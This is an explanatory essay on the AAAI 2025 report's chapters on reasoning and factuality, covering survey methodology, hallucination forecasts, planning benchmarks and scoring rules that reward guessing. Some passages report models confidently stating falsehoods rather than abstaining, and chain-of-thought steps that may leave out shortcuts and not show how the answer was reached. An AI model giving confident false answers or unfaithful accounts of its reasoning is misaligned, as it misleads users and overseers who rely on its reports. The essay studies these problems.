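# Reasoning, factuality and trustworthiness in the AAAI 2025 report on the future of AI research

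## The report, its survey and how soon respondents expected solutions

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a nonprofit scientific society founded in 1979. It organizes conferences and publishes a magazine and research proceedings. In March 2025 it published a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), with a chapter on each of 17 topics, from hardware to geopolitics. Two chapters discuss whether AI systems reason correctly and whether their output is true.

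Both chapters are largely about language models, of which ChatGPT is the best-known example. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of learned numerical weights. Its developers train it to predict the next word of text, then train it further to answer requests. A likely continuation of a text can be false, and language models sometimes present plausible but false statements as fact. Researchers call these statements hallucinations.

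Symbolic AI is an older approach that applies logic or search to explicit facts and rules, whereas a neural network uses learned weights. A simple example is a program that searches for an exam timetable in which no student has two exams at once. People can read such a program's rules and can often prove that its answer obeys them.

### The panel and the two chapters

Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who was AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, commissioned the report. She picked 24 experienced AI researchers, who worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025. They worked mostly online, through monthly calls for the whole panel and extra calls for each chapter's team, and met in person for one full day in January 2025. Rossi writes that the text is deliberately non-technical so that policy makers, funding agencies, journalists and the general public can use it. The chapters are therefore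 short. They cite papers for their claims but seldom explain the evidence in detail, and a notice at the front describes the findings as the panel members' opinions.

Christian Bessiere of the University of Montpellier, Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen and Leiden universities, and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University chaired the reasoning chapter. They argue that language models have become surprisingly good at plausible reasoning, whose conclusions are likely but not guaranteed. By contrast, they say, decades of work on symbolic AI produced sound reasoning, which cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. They want research that brings such guarantees to language models, especially where AI systems act on their own and mistakes are dangerous.

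Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia was the sole chair of the factuality chapter. He argues that getting AI systems to refrain from false statements is the largest topic in AI research today and remains far from solved. He uses "trustworthiness" to mean factuality plus understandability, robustness and respect for human values, and he surveys techniques that improve factuality or trustworthiness.

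### Who answered

Rossi also wanted the opinion of the whole AAAI community, so the society ran a survey, and 475 people responded. About 67% said their main affiliation was academia, and 19% said it was a corporate research environment. Roughly 20% were students. Respondents came mainly from North America (53%), Asia (20%) and Europe (19%). Rossi does not say how many people were invited, so readers can't calculate the response rate. For scale, the society's 2026 conference had 10,000 attendees, according to Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026).

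Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, which comes to about 260 people. If those 260 were a random sample of some larger population, the usual formula for the 95% margin of error would apply:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of people who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people. With p at one half and n at 260, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way. In the reasoning chapter, for example, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. By this formula, the share in the larger population would be between 56% and 68%.

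That range is too narrow because the formula covers only random sampling error. It assumes that every member of the population was equally likely to end up in the sample, but respondents selected themselves twice, first by answering the survey and then by opting into the questions on reasoning. Researchers who have spent their careers on logic have more reason to do both, and 79% of those who answered said reasoning was relevant to their own research. More respondents of the same kind would shrink the 6 points without reducing this bias.

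About 215 of the 475 respondents did not take the reasoning questions, and about 161 of the 260 who did chose "at least half". The share would have been 34% if all 215 had answered and disagreed, and 79% if they had all agreed. Both extremes are very unlikely, but reading 61.8% as the view of even these 475 people assumes that those who skipped the topic think like those who took it.

The panel warns in two other chapters that respondents selected themselves and that readers must bear the bias in mind. These are the chapter on embodied AI, whose questions 31% of respondents answered, and *AI Perception vs. Reality*, where the figure was 36%. The reasoning and factuality chapters have no such warning, and Kautz does not say how many people answered his questions. If the share was close to those two, his percentages rest on 150 to 170 people, and the margin of error from chance alone rises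 to between 7 and 8 points.

The report also omits the survey's dates and the wording of the questions behind these two chapters, although the embodied AI and perception chapters list theirs. The dates matter because the field moves quickly. The reasoning chapter cites DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained specifically to reason, which came out in January 2025, but readers cannot tell whether respondents answered before or after its release.

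### "Soon" and "solved"

Kautz reports that around 60% of respondents disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. He summarizes this at the start of his chapter by saying that "most scientists are pessimistic" about a solution in the near future, but the survey answer does not support that wording.

"Soon" has no date, so a respondent who took it to mean "within a year" could disagree and still expect a solution by 2028. "Solved" has no threshold either. Someone who expects language models to go from one false answer in ten to one in a thousand might not call the problem solved, since that error rate would still matter in a hospital. It is even harder to say what respondents were forecasting about trustworthiness, because 59% of them also agreed that the concept is ill-defined as it stands. As for "scientists", about a fifth of respondents were students. This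 is the least of the problems, since many of them presumably do research, but the headline still generalizes from a self-selected group of AAAI respondents to a whole profession.

The figure may understate the skepticism in one respect, because the 40% who did not disagree may include people who were neutral. On two agree-or-disagree statements in the report's chapter on evaluation, 17% and 25% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. If the factuality question had a similar middle option and drew a similar share, only 15% to 23% agreed that a solution was near. So the answer is decent evidence that few of the people who cared enough to respond expected an imminent and complete fix. It is very little evidence of how much improvement they expected, or by when.

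Some respondents objected to the idea of "solving" factuality and trustworthiness. Kautz lists a written suggestion that work should focus on risk and mitigation instead, and another that whether a system is trustworthy depends on the domain and on what the organization and the user want from it. Both seem right, and they would also make for a better survey question. One can't measure whether factuality is "solved", but one can measure how often a system errs in a particular use, how serious an error is there and who is likely to catch it.

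### Forecasts with dates on them

An earlier survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked a more careful question than the AAAI report did. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, including AAAI's own conference, took part. The survey covered 39 tasks and asked when AI could feasibly do them. A task counted as feasible once a top laboratory with ample resources would need under a year to build a system for it, should it decide to try. Two of the tasks come close to factuality: answering factoid questions and answering open-ended factual questions, both with access to the web.

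For each of four tasks, participants gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2045. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Anyone can later score such a forecast against what happened.

They also tested how much the wording affected the answers. They gave a random half of the participants fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. Asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. The change of format doubled the answer even though the question had a written definition, so the unpublished wording of "soon be solved" could matter a good deal. The combined forecast for the same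 milestone also came 13 years earlier in 2023 than in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers, though experts in AI, may have no particular skill at forecasting.

The perception chapter reports that 59% of respondents to the AAAI survey favored a public repository of forecasts of AI capabilities, with regular checks on their accuracy. The chapter breaks this down into 40% who agreed and 29% who strongly agreed, which adds up to 69%, so one of the numbers is wrong. The factuality forecast could not go into such a repository, because there is no date by which it could be proved wrong.

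Several executives gave dates. In June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience in New Delhi that hallucination would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will ...*, also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who said of the problem, "This isn't fixable." Also in June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The scientist and author Gary Marcus offered to bet him $25,000 that they would not be. Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* quotes posts by Marcus, who said that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

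Raza Habib, then chief executive of the London startup Humanloop, gave the shortest timeline and the most explicit reasoning. According to Fortune (2024), he argued in April of that year that a language model is well calibrated before developers train it on human preferences, meaning that its confidence in an answer tracks how likely the answer is to be true. He said that training on preferences then undoes this calibration. Since the knowledge is already there, he argued, it only has to be preserved, and he expected that to happen "within a year".

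All of these deadlines had passed by the end of 2025, and hallucinations were still a problem. In September 2025, three months after the later of Altman's two dates, his company OpenAI published *Why language models hallucinate*, which describes hallucinations as "stubbornly hard to fully solve". OpenAI also reported there that GPT-5, its new model at the time, had significantly fewer hallucinations. Altman was therefore arguably right about "much better", but wrong that people would have stopped talking about the problem. Habib's timetable failed, but his diagnosis held up better, since OpenAI also blames training, along with evaluation, for rewarding a guess over an admission of uncertainty. Suleyman's forecast is harder to score, even with a number attached, because an error rate of 20% is meaningless without a fixed set of questions. A model that does well on easy questions may fail badly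 on obscure ones.

If "soon" meant by the end of 2025 and "solved" meant gone, the AAAI majority who disagreed were right and the executives were wrong. If "soon" meant within five or ten years, it is too early to tell. Habib did not think the date mattered much. He pointed out that search engines return a ranked list of links and that newer services attach citations, so people already use tools that tolerate faults. This is close to what the AAAI respondents meant by mitigation.

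### Reception and the later panels

Journalists reported the 60% figure in different ways. Search Engine Journal's *AI Researchers Warn* reported it as 60% of "AI researchers" expressing pessimism, while Shein (2025), in *How Can AI Be Used Safely?*, wrote only that "some AI experts" were pessimistic. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* attributed the reasoning chapter's survey answer on symbolic techniques to over 60 percent of researchers, without mentioning that it came from those who had opted into the topic.

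Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* quotes an email in which Kautz wrote that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimate the best AI systems, and that perception runs "about a year or two behind the technology". If he is right, the report's survey partly measures an out-of-date impression.

AAAI followed the report with video discussions. The first, on human-level AI, appeared in December 2025, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). In January 2026, Hoos and Kambhampati discussed reasoning, with Rossi as moderator. Their topics included the definition of reasoning, planning, guarantees, and why AI should not imitate human reasoning (Smith, 2026, *AAAI presidential panel*). In July 2026, Rossi moderated a discussion of factuality with Kautz, Oren Etzioni of the University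 of Washington and Kush Varshney of IBM. Their topics included why preventing false outputs "remains AI's toughest problem" (Smith, 2026, in a second *AAAI presidential panel* notice).

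## Reasoning with and without guarantees

The AAAI report uses "reasoning" to mean deriving new information from given knowledge. Only sound reasoning guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, and even a sound method can reach a false conclusion if it starts from a false premise.

The report's chapter on reasoning mentions three kinds of inference. Deduction draws out what the premises already imply. If every nurse at a clinic has had a flu shot and Maria is a nurse there, then Maria has had a flu shot. Induction generalizes from cases, such as predicting that the train will be late next Monday because it has been late every Monday this year. Abduction picks an explanation for an observation, such as concluding from a wet street that it rained overnight. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion when the premises are true, since the train may be on time next Monday and a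 burst pipe may have wet the street.

### A schedule that does not exist

Suppose an office must schedule three one-hour meetings, on budget, hiring and safety, at 9 or 10 o'clock. Ana has to attend budget and hiring, Ben hiring and safety, and Chloe budget and safety. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of formal constraints can all hold at once, might begin by putting budget at 9. Hiring must then be at 10 so that Ana can attend both, and safety at 9 so that Ben can, but this puts Chloe in two meetings at once. Putting budget at 10 fails in the same way. Budget can only be at 9 or 10, so the solver has proved that no schedule exists.

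A language model might instead propose budget at 9, hiring at 10 and safety at 9, and explain that neither Ana nor Ben has a clash. The explanation is true, and a busy reader would probably accept it. Today's best models would very likely spot a conflict this small, but the reader would still have to trust the model. A proposed schedule is easy to check, person by person. The answer "there is no schedule" is much harder to check because it rules out every possible schedule, of which there are 8 with three meetings and over a billion with thirty.

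In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested this kind of failure in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. They gave 100 block-stacking puzzles with impossible goals to o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. It identified 27 as impossible and returned an empty plan for 19. For the other 54, it produced a complete plan that could not work.

### The argument for guarantees

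The chairs never set out their case step by step, but it comes to this:

1. Language models pick up patterns of reasoning from very large amounts of text.
2. Reasoning of this kind is plausible and carries no guarantee.
3. AI systems that act on their own in safety-critical work need guarantees.
4. So researchers must add guarantees to the reasoning of language models.

Text is no longer the only source of these patterns. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 also used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems with checkable answers and received a reward for correct ones. In 2024, Kambhampati's group had already distinguished older models, which it called "approximate retrievers", from o1, which it called an "approximate reasoner". The argument still largely holds, because rewarding correct answers makes them more frequent but doesn't rule out wrong ones.

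The claim that such reasoning carries no guarantee is the best supported of the four. In a sound deduction, a conclusion that follows from two facts still follows when a third is added. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a test of 38 models on graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant detail. When the models gave no explanation, the detail cut their accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%. Their answers were about as stable over five rounds with the detail as without it (0.867 against 0.860, where 1 means no change), so asking the same question again would be a poor way to catch these errors.

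A solver's guarantee also covers only the constraints somebody has written down. If nobody enters Chloe's safety meeting, the solver will return a schedule that provably satisfies every stated constraint but doesn't work in practice.

Autonomous systems in dangerous work don't always need guarantees, and a high measured success rate could sometimes be enough. People already accept the judgment of surgeons and pilots, who have training and a track record but can't prove their reasoning is correct. Whether a system needs a guarantee depends on how high its success rate has to be and whether anyone can measure it.

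Long tasks push the required rate up quickly. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, then the chance of completing T steps without an error is

P(no errors) = p^T

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) calculates the chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error. It is just under 37% at 99.99% accuracy per step and below 0.005% at 99.9%. A 99% chance would require no more than about one error per million steps. Lawsen objects that the formula ignores a model's ability to notice its own limits and adapt. If the system with 99.99% accuracy caught and repaired nine out of ten of its errors, its chance of success would rise from about 37% to about 90%.

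Very low failure rates are also hard to measure. A standard rule of thumb is that if a system passes n tests in a row, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need three million clean runs, and the result would apply only to tasks like the ones they tested. For example, Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of puzzles with 3 to 5 blocks but only 23.6% of those with 6 to 20. A proof, by contrast, covers every case that fits the formal description, however unusual.

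A measured error rate can be enough where tasks are short, resemble the tests and allow mistakes to be undone. The case for guarantees is much stronger where a single mistake is irreversible. Even there, the guarantee doesn't have to be added to the language model, since an operator could leave the irreversible steps to a person. Some tasks, such as being tactful with a frightened patient, can't be stated formally, so no one could prove anything about them.

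### What respondents count as reasoning

The survey asked which properties a process must have before one can call it reasoning. Among the roughly 260 people who took the reasoning questions, the answers were:

| Required property | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Knowledge can be incorporated | 77.5% |
| Explanations can be provided | 72.5% |
| Several steps lead to the conclusion | 56.9% |
| It involves a search process | 44.7% |
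| Correct results are guaranteed | 37.4% |
| It uses a formal system and a solver | 23.7% |

The chairs think the two lowest figures reflect the recent focus on plausible reasoning, probably because of generative AI. They suggest the field may need to communicate the importance and success of formal methods better.

But respondents may know formal methods well and still reject the idea that reasoning requires a guarantee. A doctor who infers pneumonia from a cough, a fever and a shadow on an X-ray is reasoning, even though the diagnosis may be wrong. Other answers support this interpretation, since 71.7% rated explainability and verifiability as very important and 76.9% said the same of integrating learning with reasoning. Respondents seem to want verification without making it part of the definition of reasoning.

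The chairs waver in their position. They agree with the respondents in that their definition counts plausible reasoning as reasoning, but they put the word in quotation marks when they ask whether the "reasoning" of language models can be trusted.

### Planning tests from 2023 to 2026

Kambhampati's doubts about language models rest largely on planning, the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, averaged over several kinds of problem. GPT-4 solved about 34% of Blocksworld puzzles, which involve rearranging stacks of blocks. When they renamed the actions and objects in these puzzles, it solved between 0% and 9%, depending on the prompt. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program,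 so they concluded that the model relied mainly on matching familiar patterns.

In 2024, o1-preview solved nearly all of the small Blocksworld puzzles but only 52.8% of the disguised ones. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every one in about a quarter of a second. These results changed the view of Kambhampati's group. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) described models like o1 as much better but "still fallible" generators of plans that should be paired with a checker.

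These scores are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. In an updated version of the study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234 with half an hour per task on one processor core.

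Disguising the tasks with random names lowered Gemini's total only to 231. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognized four of the eight domains despite the disguise, so memory may have helped there. In the other four, it solved just seven fewer tasks when they were disguised. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in another, where a conventional planner solved 34. Gemini also used far more computing power than the planner.

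The older tests supported two claims, that language models can't plan and that their plans carry no guarantee. Only the second still holds. Corrêa and colleagues had to run every plan through a checking program and discard the invalid ones. They also couldn't assume that a model would find a plan whenever one existed.

Smaller models may also have a more specific weakness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds to models with up to 27 billion weights. They then compared statistical explanations of the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best one used two abilities and multiplied a probability of success for each:

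P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ is a model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability. The formula multiplies the two terms, so strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. One ability was judging whether an action is possible and what it would change, and the other was judging which situations a sequence of actions can reach. Larger models and written reasoning steps improved the judgment of single actions but had little effect on the judgment of what is reachable, which is needed to tell whether any schedule exists for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

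### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, three months after the AAAI report, six Apple researchers published the best-known critique of reasoning models (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). *The Illusion of Thinking* used four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 8 disks need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

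The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each level of difficulty and checked every move with a simulator. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Near the collapse they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

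Lawsen replied within days, in a paper mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying it was meant as "obvious satire", but it contained serious objections. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the Apple team had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models succeeded very often, though Lawsen ran few trials.

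Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the larger River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but defended the rest. They pointed out that with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, far too early for lack of space to be the reason. Models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), an independent replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly supported both sides. The researchers restricted River Crossing to solvable cases, and the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer a problem. The model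 still began to fail at around 8 disks.

The Apple team had therefore found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures exactly, but "illusion" was the wrong word for it. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves done in their heads, and nobody would conclude from this that they cannot reason. The length at which models fail has also increased. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, though on a different kind of task. Still, a model can have a correct procedure for a long task and fail to follow it to the end.

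### Usually right and always right

Failures on hard puzzles don't show how dependable models are on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this in November 2026 with 544 questions, some with images, in 136 families of four closely related versions. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The Google researchers tested 18 models. On a single try, the five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Given several tries, these five solved at least one question in every family, so they had the ability. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on every try and every related version, the five averaged 85.8%, which means they failed at least once in about 19 of the 136 families on average. The best model reached 92.4%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over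 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families a model solved at least once and the share it solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These numbers probably overstate how often the models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong in four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. Miscounting mugs, for example, is an error of perception rather than inference. This distinction matters less to an operator who wants to leave a system unattended, because an agent that misreads a gauge will act on the wrong number however well it reasons afterward.

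The test also shows why a single-try score is a poor substitute for a guarantee. A buyer who saw 97% might expect occasional random errors, but the model might instead fail on particular versions of a task that it otherwise handles. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy either. In the economics experiment, an irrelevant detail made models less accurate without making their answers less stable.

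### Chain of thought

Kautz's factuality chapter lists chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer, among the ways to make models more factual. He refers readers to the reasoning chapter for details, but that chapter never discusses chain of thought. The omission is awkward because chain of thought is central to how reasoning models work.

Everything a language model has written so far becomes input for the next word, so it can use written steps like scratch paper. For example, it can record that hiring must be at 10 and use this fact later. At first, users asked for such steps or showed the model worked examples. This raised GPT-4's score on Blocksworld only from 34.3% to 35.6%. The larger gains came when developers used reinforcement learning to train models to produce long chains of steps.

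The steps a model writes out may not show how it reached its answer. Evidence from 2026 suggests that newer models can solve increasingly hard problems with few or no visible steps, and that models sometimes take shortcuts that their written steps leave out. Huang and colleagues found a related gap between models' internal activity and what they state. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' stated verdicts were right 50% of the time.

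How much this matters depends on why the reader wants the steps. A reader who wants to know whether a conclusion follows can check the steps, because a valid proof is valid however the model came to write it. If the model writes that Chloe would be in two meetings at 9, anyone can confirm it. But a reader who wants to know why the model gave its answer, perhaps to find out whether an irrelevant detail affected it, needs the steps to show how the model actually reached that answer. The 72.5% of respondents who said that reasoning requires that "explanations can be provided" may have meant either kind of explanation.

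## Factuality, hallucination and trustworthiness

Good reasoning alone does not make an AI system's output true, because a valid argument from a false premise can reach a false conclusion. In the factuality chapter of the AAAI report, Kautz calls a system factual if it refrains from outputting false statements. A program that says "I don't know" to every question would meet this definition but be useless, so any sensible measure of factuality has to count how many questions a system actually answers as well as the errors it avoids.

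### Right, wrong and unanswered

Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Declined to answer | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 9% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Abstention is declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. This rate is 30 out of 40 for model A and 5 out of 55 for model B. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

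The name is a little misleading, because the hallucination rate is not the chance that a given answer is false. Model A's rate is three quarters, but a third of its answers are false (30 of 90). The rate is only informative alongside the accuracy, since a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many false answers.

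### Why models make things up

Kautz attributes hallucination to language models' "reconstructive memory", meaning that they rebuild a fact from scattered fragments each time instead of looking it up in a fixed store. This description is fair, but we can't use it to predict which facts a model will get wrong. A model recalls the capital of France by the same process as an obscure town councillor's birthday, yet it almost never gets the capital wrong.

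Kalai and colleagues, three of whom did the work at OpenAI, prove that a model trained to predict the next word will produce some errors even if its training text contains none. False training data, which people often blame for false output, is therefore not the only cause.

Their proof links generating statements to classifying them as valid or as errors. It uses a set of statements, half of them true and drawn from the same source as the training text, and half random errors. Any language model can classify these statements. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error if not. Suppose 20% of the true statements fall below the threshold because the model cannot tell them from errors. The first stage of training tends to make a model calibrated, which here means that the share of its own output below the threshold matches the share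 of real text below it. So about 20% of what the model writes will also fall below the threshold. The true statements there are few and each has a tiny probability, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

The general result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The factor of 2 arises because only half the statements are true, so 20% of the true ones is 10% of the whole. For birthdays, V/E is very small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

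The sorting works better for some kinds of facts than for others. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only learn the ones in its training data. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate the share of birthdays missing from that data. If 20 of the first 100 birds you see on an island belong to species you have seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

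The 20% figure is approximate. For birthdays, the full bound subtracts 2/364, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the share of facts seen once, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last term is about 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate for a calibrated model drops from 20% to about 8%. With 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get close to 20%, so the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

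Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. The bound doesn't apply to a program that always says "I don't know", because such a program isn't calibrated, and developers can train a model to abstain in later stages of training. The need to abstain complicates Raza Habib's 2024 claim that developers only need to preserve the calibration of the first stage. A calibrated model may correctly give each of five dates a 20% chance, but if it then states one of them, it will be wrong four times out of five. To avoid such errors, it must also use those probabilities to decide when to abstain.

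The birthday model doesn't explain invented references. Publications usually appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers, yet language models became notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is close to Kautz's idea of reconstructive memory. The birthday model therefore covers errors about facts that were barely in the training data, while this second explanation covers errors about facts that were there many times but that the model stored poorly. Better models should fix more of the second kind of error.

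### Why tests reward guessing

Later training removes many of these errors, but developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave a little, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

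The classic remedy is a penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention earns 0. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% confident, with a penalty of 3 above 75%, and with a penalty of 9 above 90%.

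Kalai and colleagues tested how much the scoring rule matters by giving four leading models the SimpleQA questions in February 2026, with and without a consistency check. In the check, a model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains.

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Penalized score without check | Penalized score with check |
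|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The penalized score uses L = 1, so it equals the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. For GPT-5, this means the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions but lowered accuracy by 7 points. Most users would accept that loss, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. The check still missed wrong answers on 14% of questions, since a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

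Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each test question, which they call an open rubric. Telling GPT-5 about the penalty of 1 raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the check. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so the program that never answers would have beaten them all. With a stated penalty of zero, they used a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. They report that this improved accuracy, but it is weaker evidence for the original check.

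The experiment shows what a scoring rule favors, but not how far scoring rules caused the models' habits. Still, the AAAI survey might have benefited from asking about changes to how tests score "I don't know", which was not among the six ways to improve factuality it offered respondents. The six ranged from fact-checking tools to better data, and 73% of respondents rated one of them, new neural network architectures, as important or very important.

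### Scores since the report

Kautz's evidence that factuality is "far from solved" comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark he credits to Google, although the paper in his reference list shows that it is OpenAI's. He notes that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The best score in the original 2024 paper was 42.7%. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher in the Nature experiment, at 71%, but Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored only 37%.

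These percentages are a poor guide to how models do on ordinary questions. OpenAI chose questions for SimpleQA that GPT-4 had trouble with, and the test is meant to measure what a model remembers without looking anything up. The accuracy figures also don't separate wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer. Gemini 3 Pro got about 28% of the questions wrong and declined only about 1%, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 got about 30% wrong and declined about a third.

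The test itself had faults. In September 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google published *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, because the original contained incorrect reference answers, redundant questions and too many questions on some topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result at the time, an F-score of 55.6%. For C correct answers to N questions, of which the model attempted M, the F-score is

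F = 2C/(N + M)

This gives only a little credit for abstaining. Model A from the example above would still score higher than model B, 63% to 60%, despite giving six times as many wrong answers. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, which is 28% for a model scoring 55.6%.

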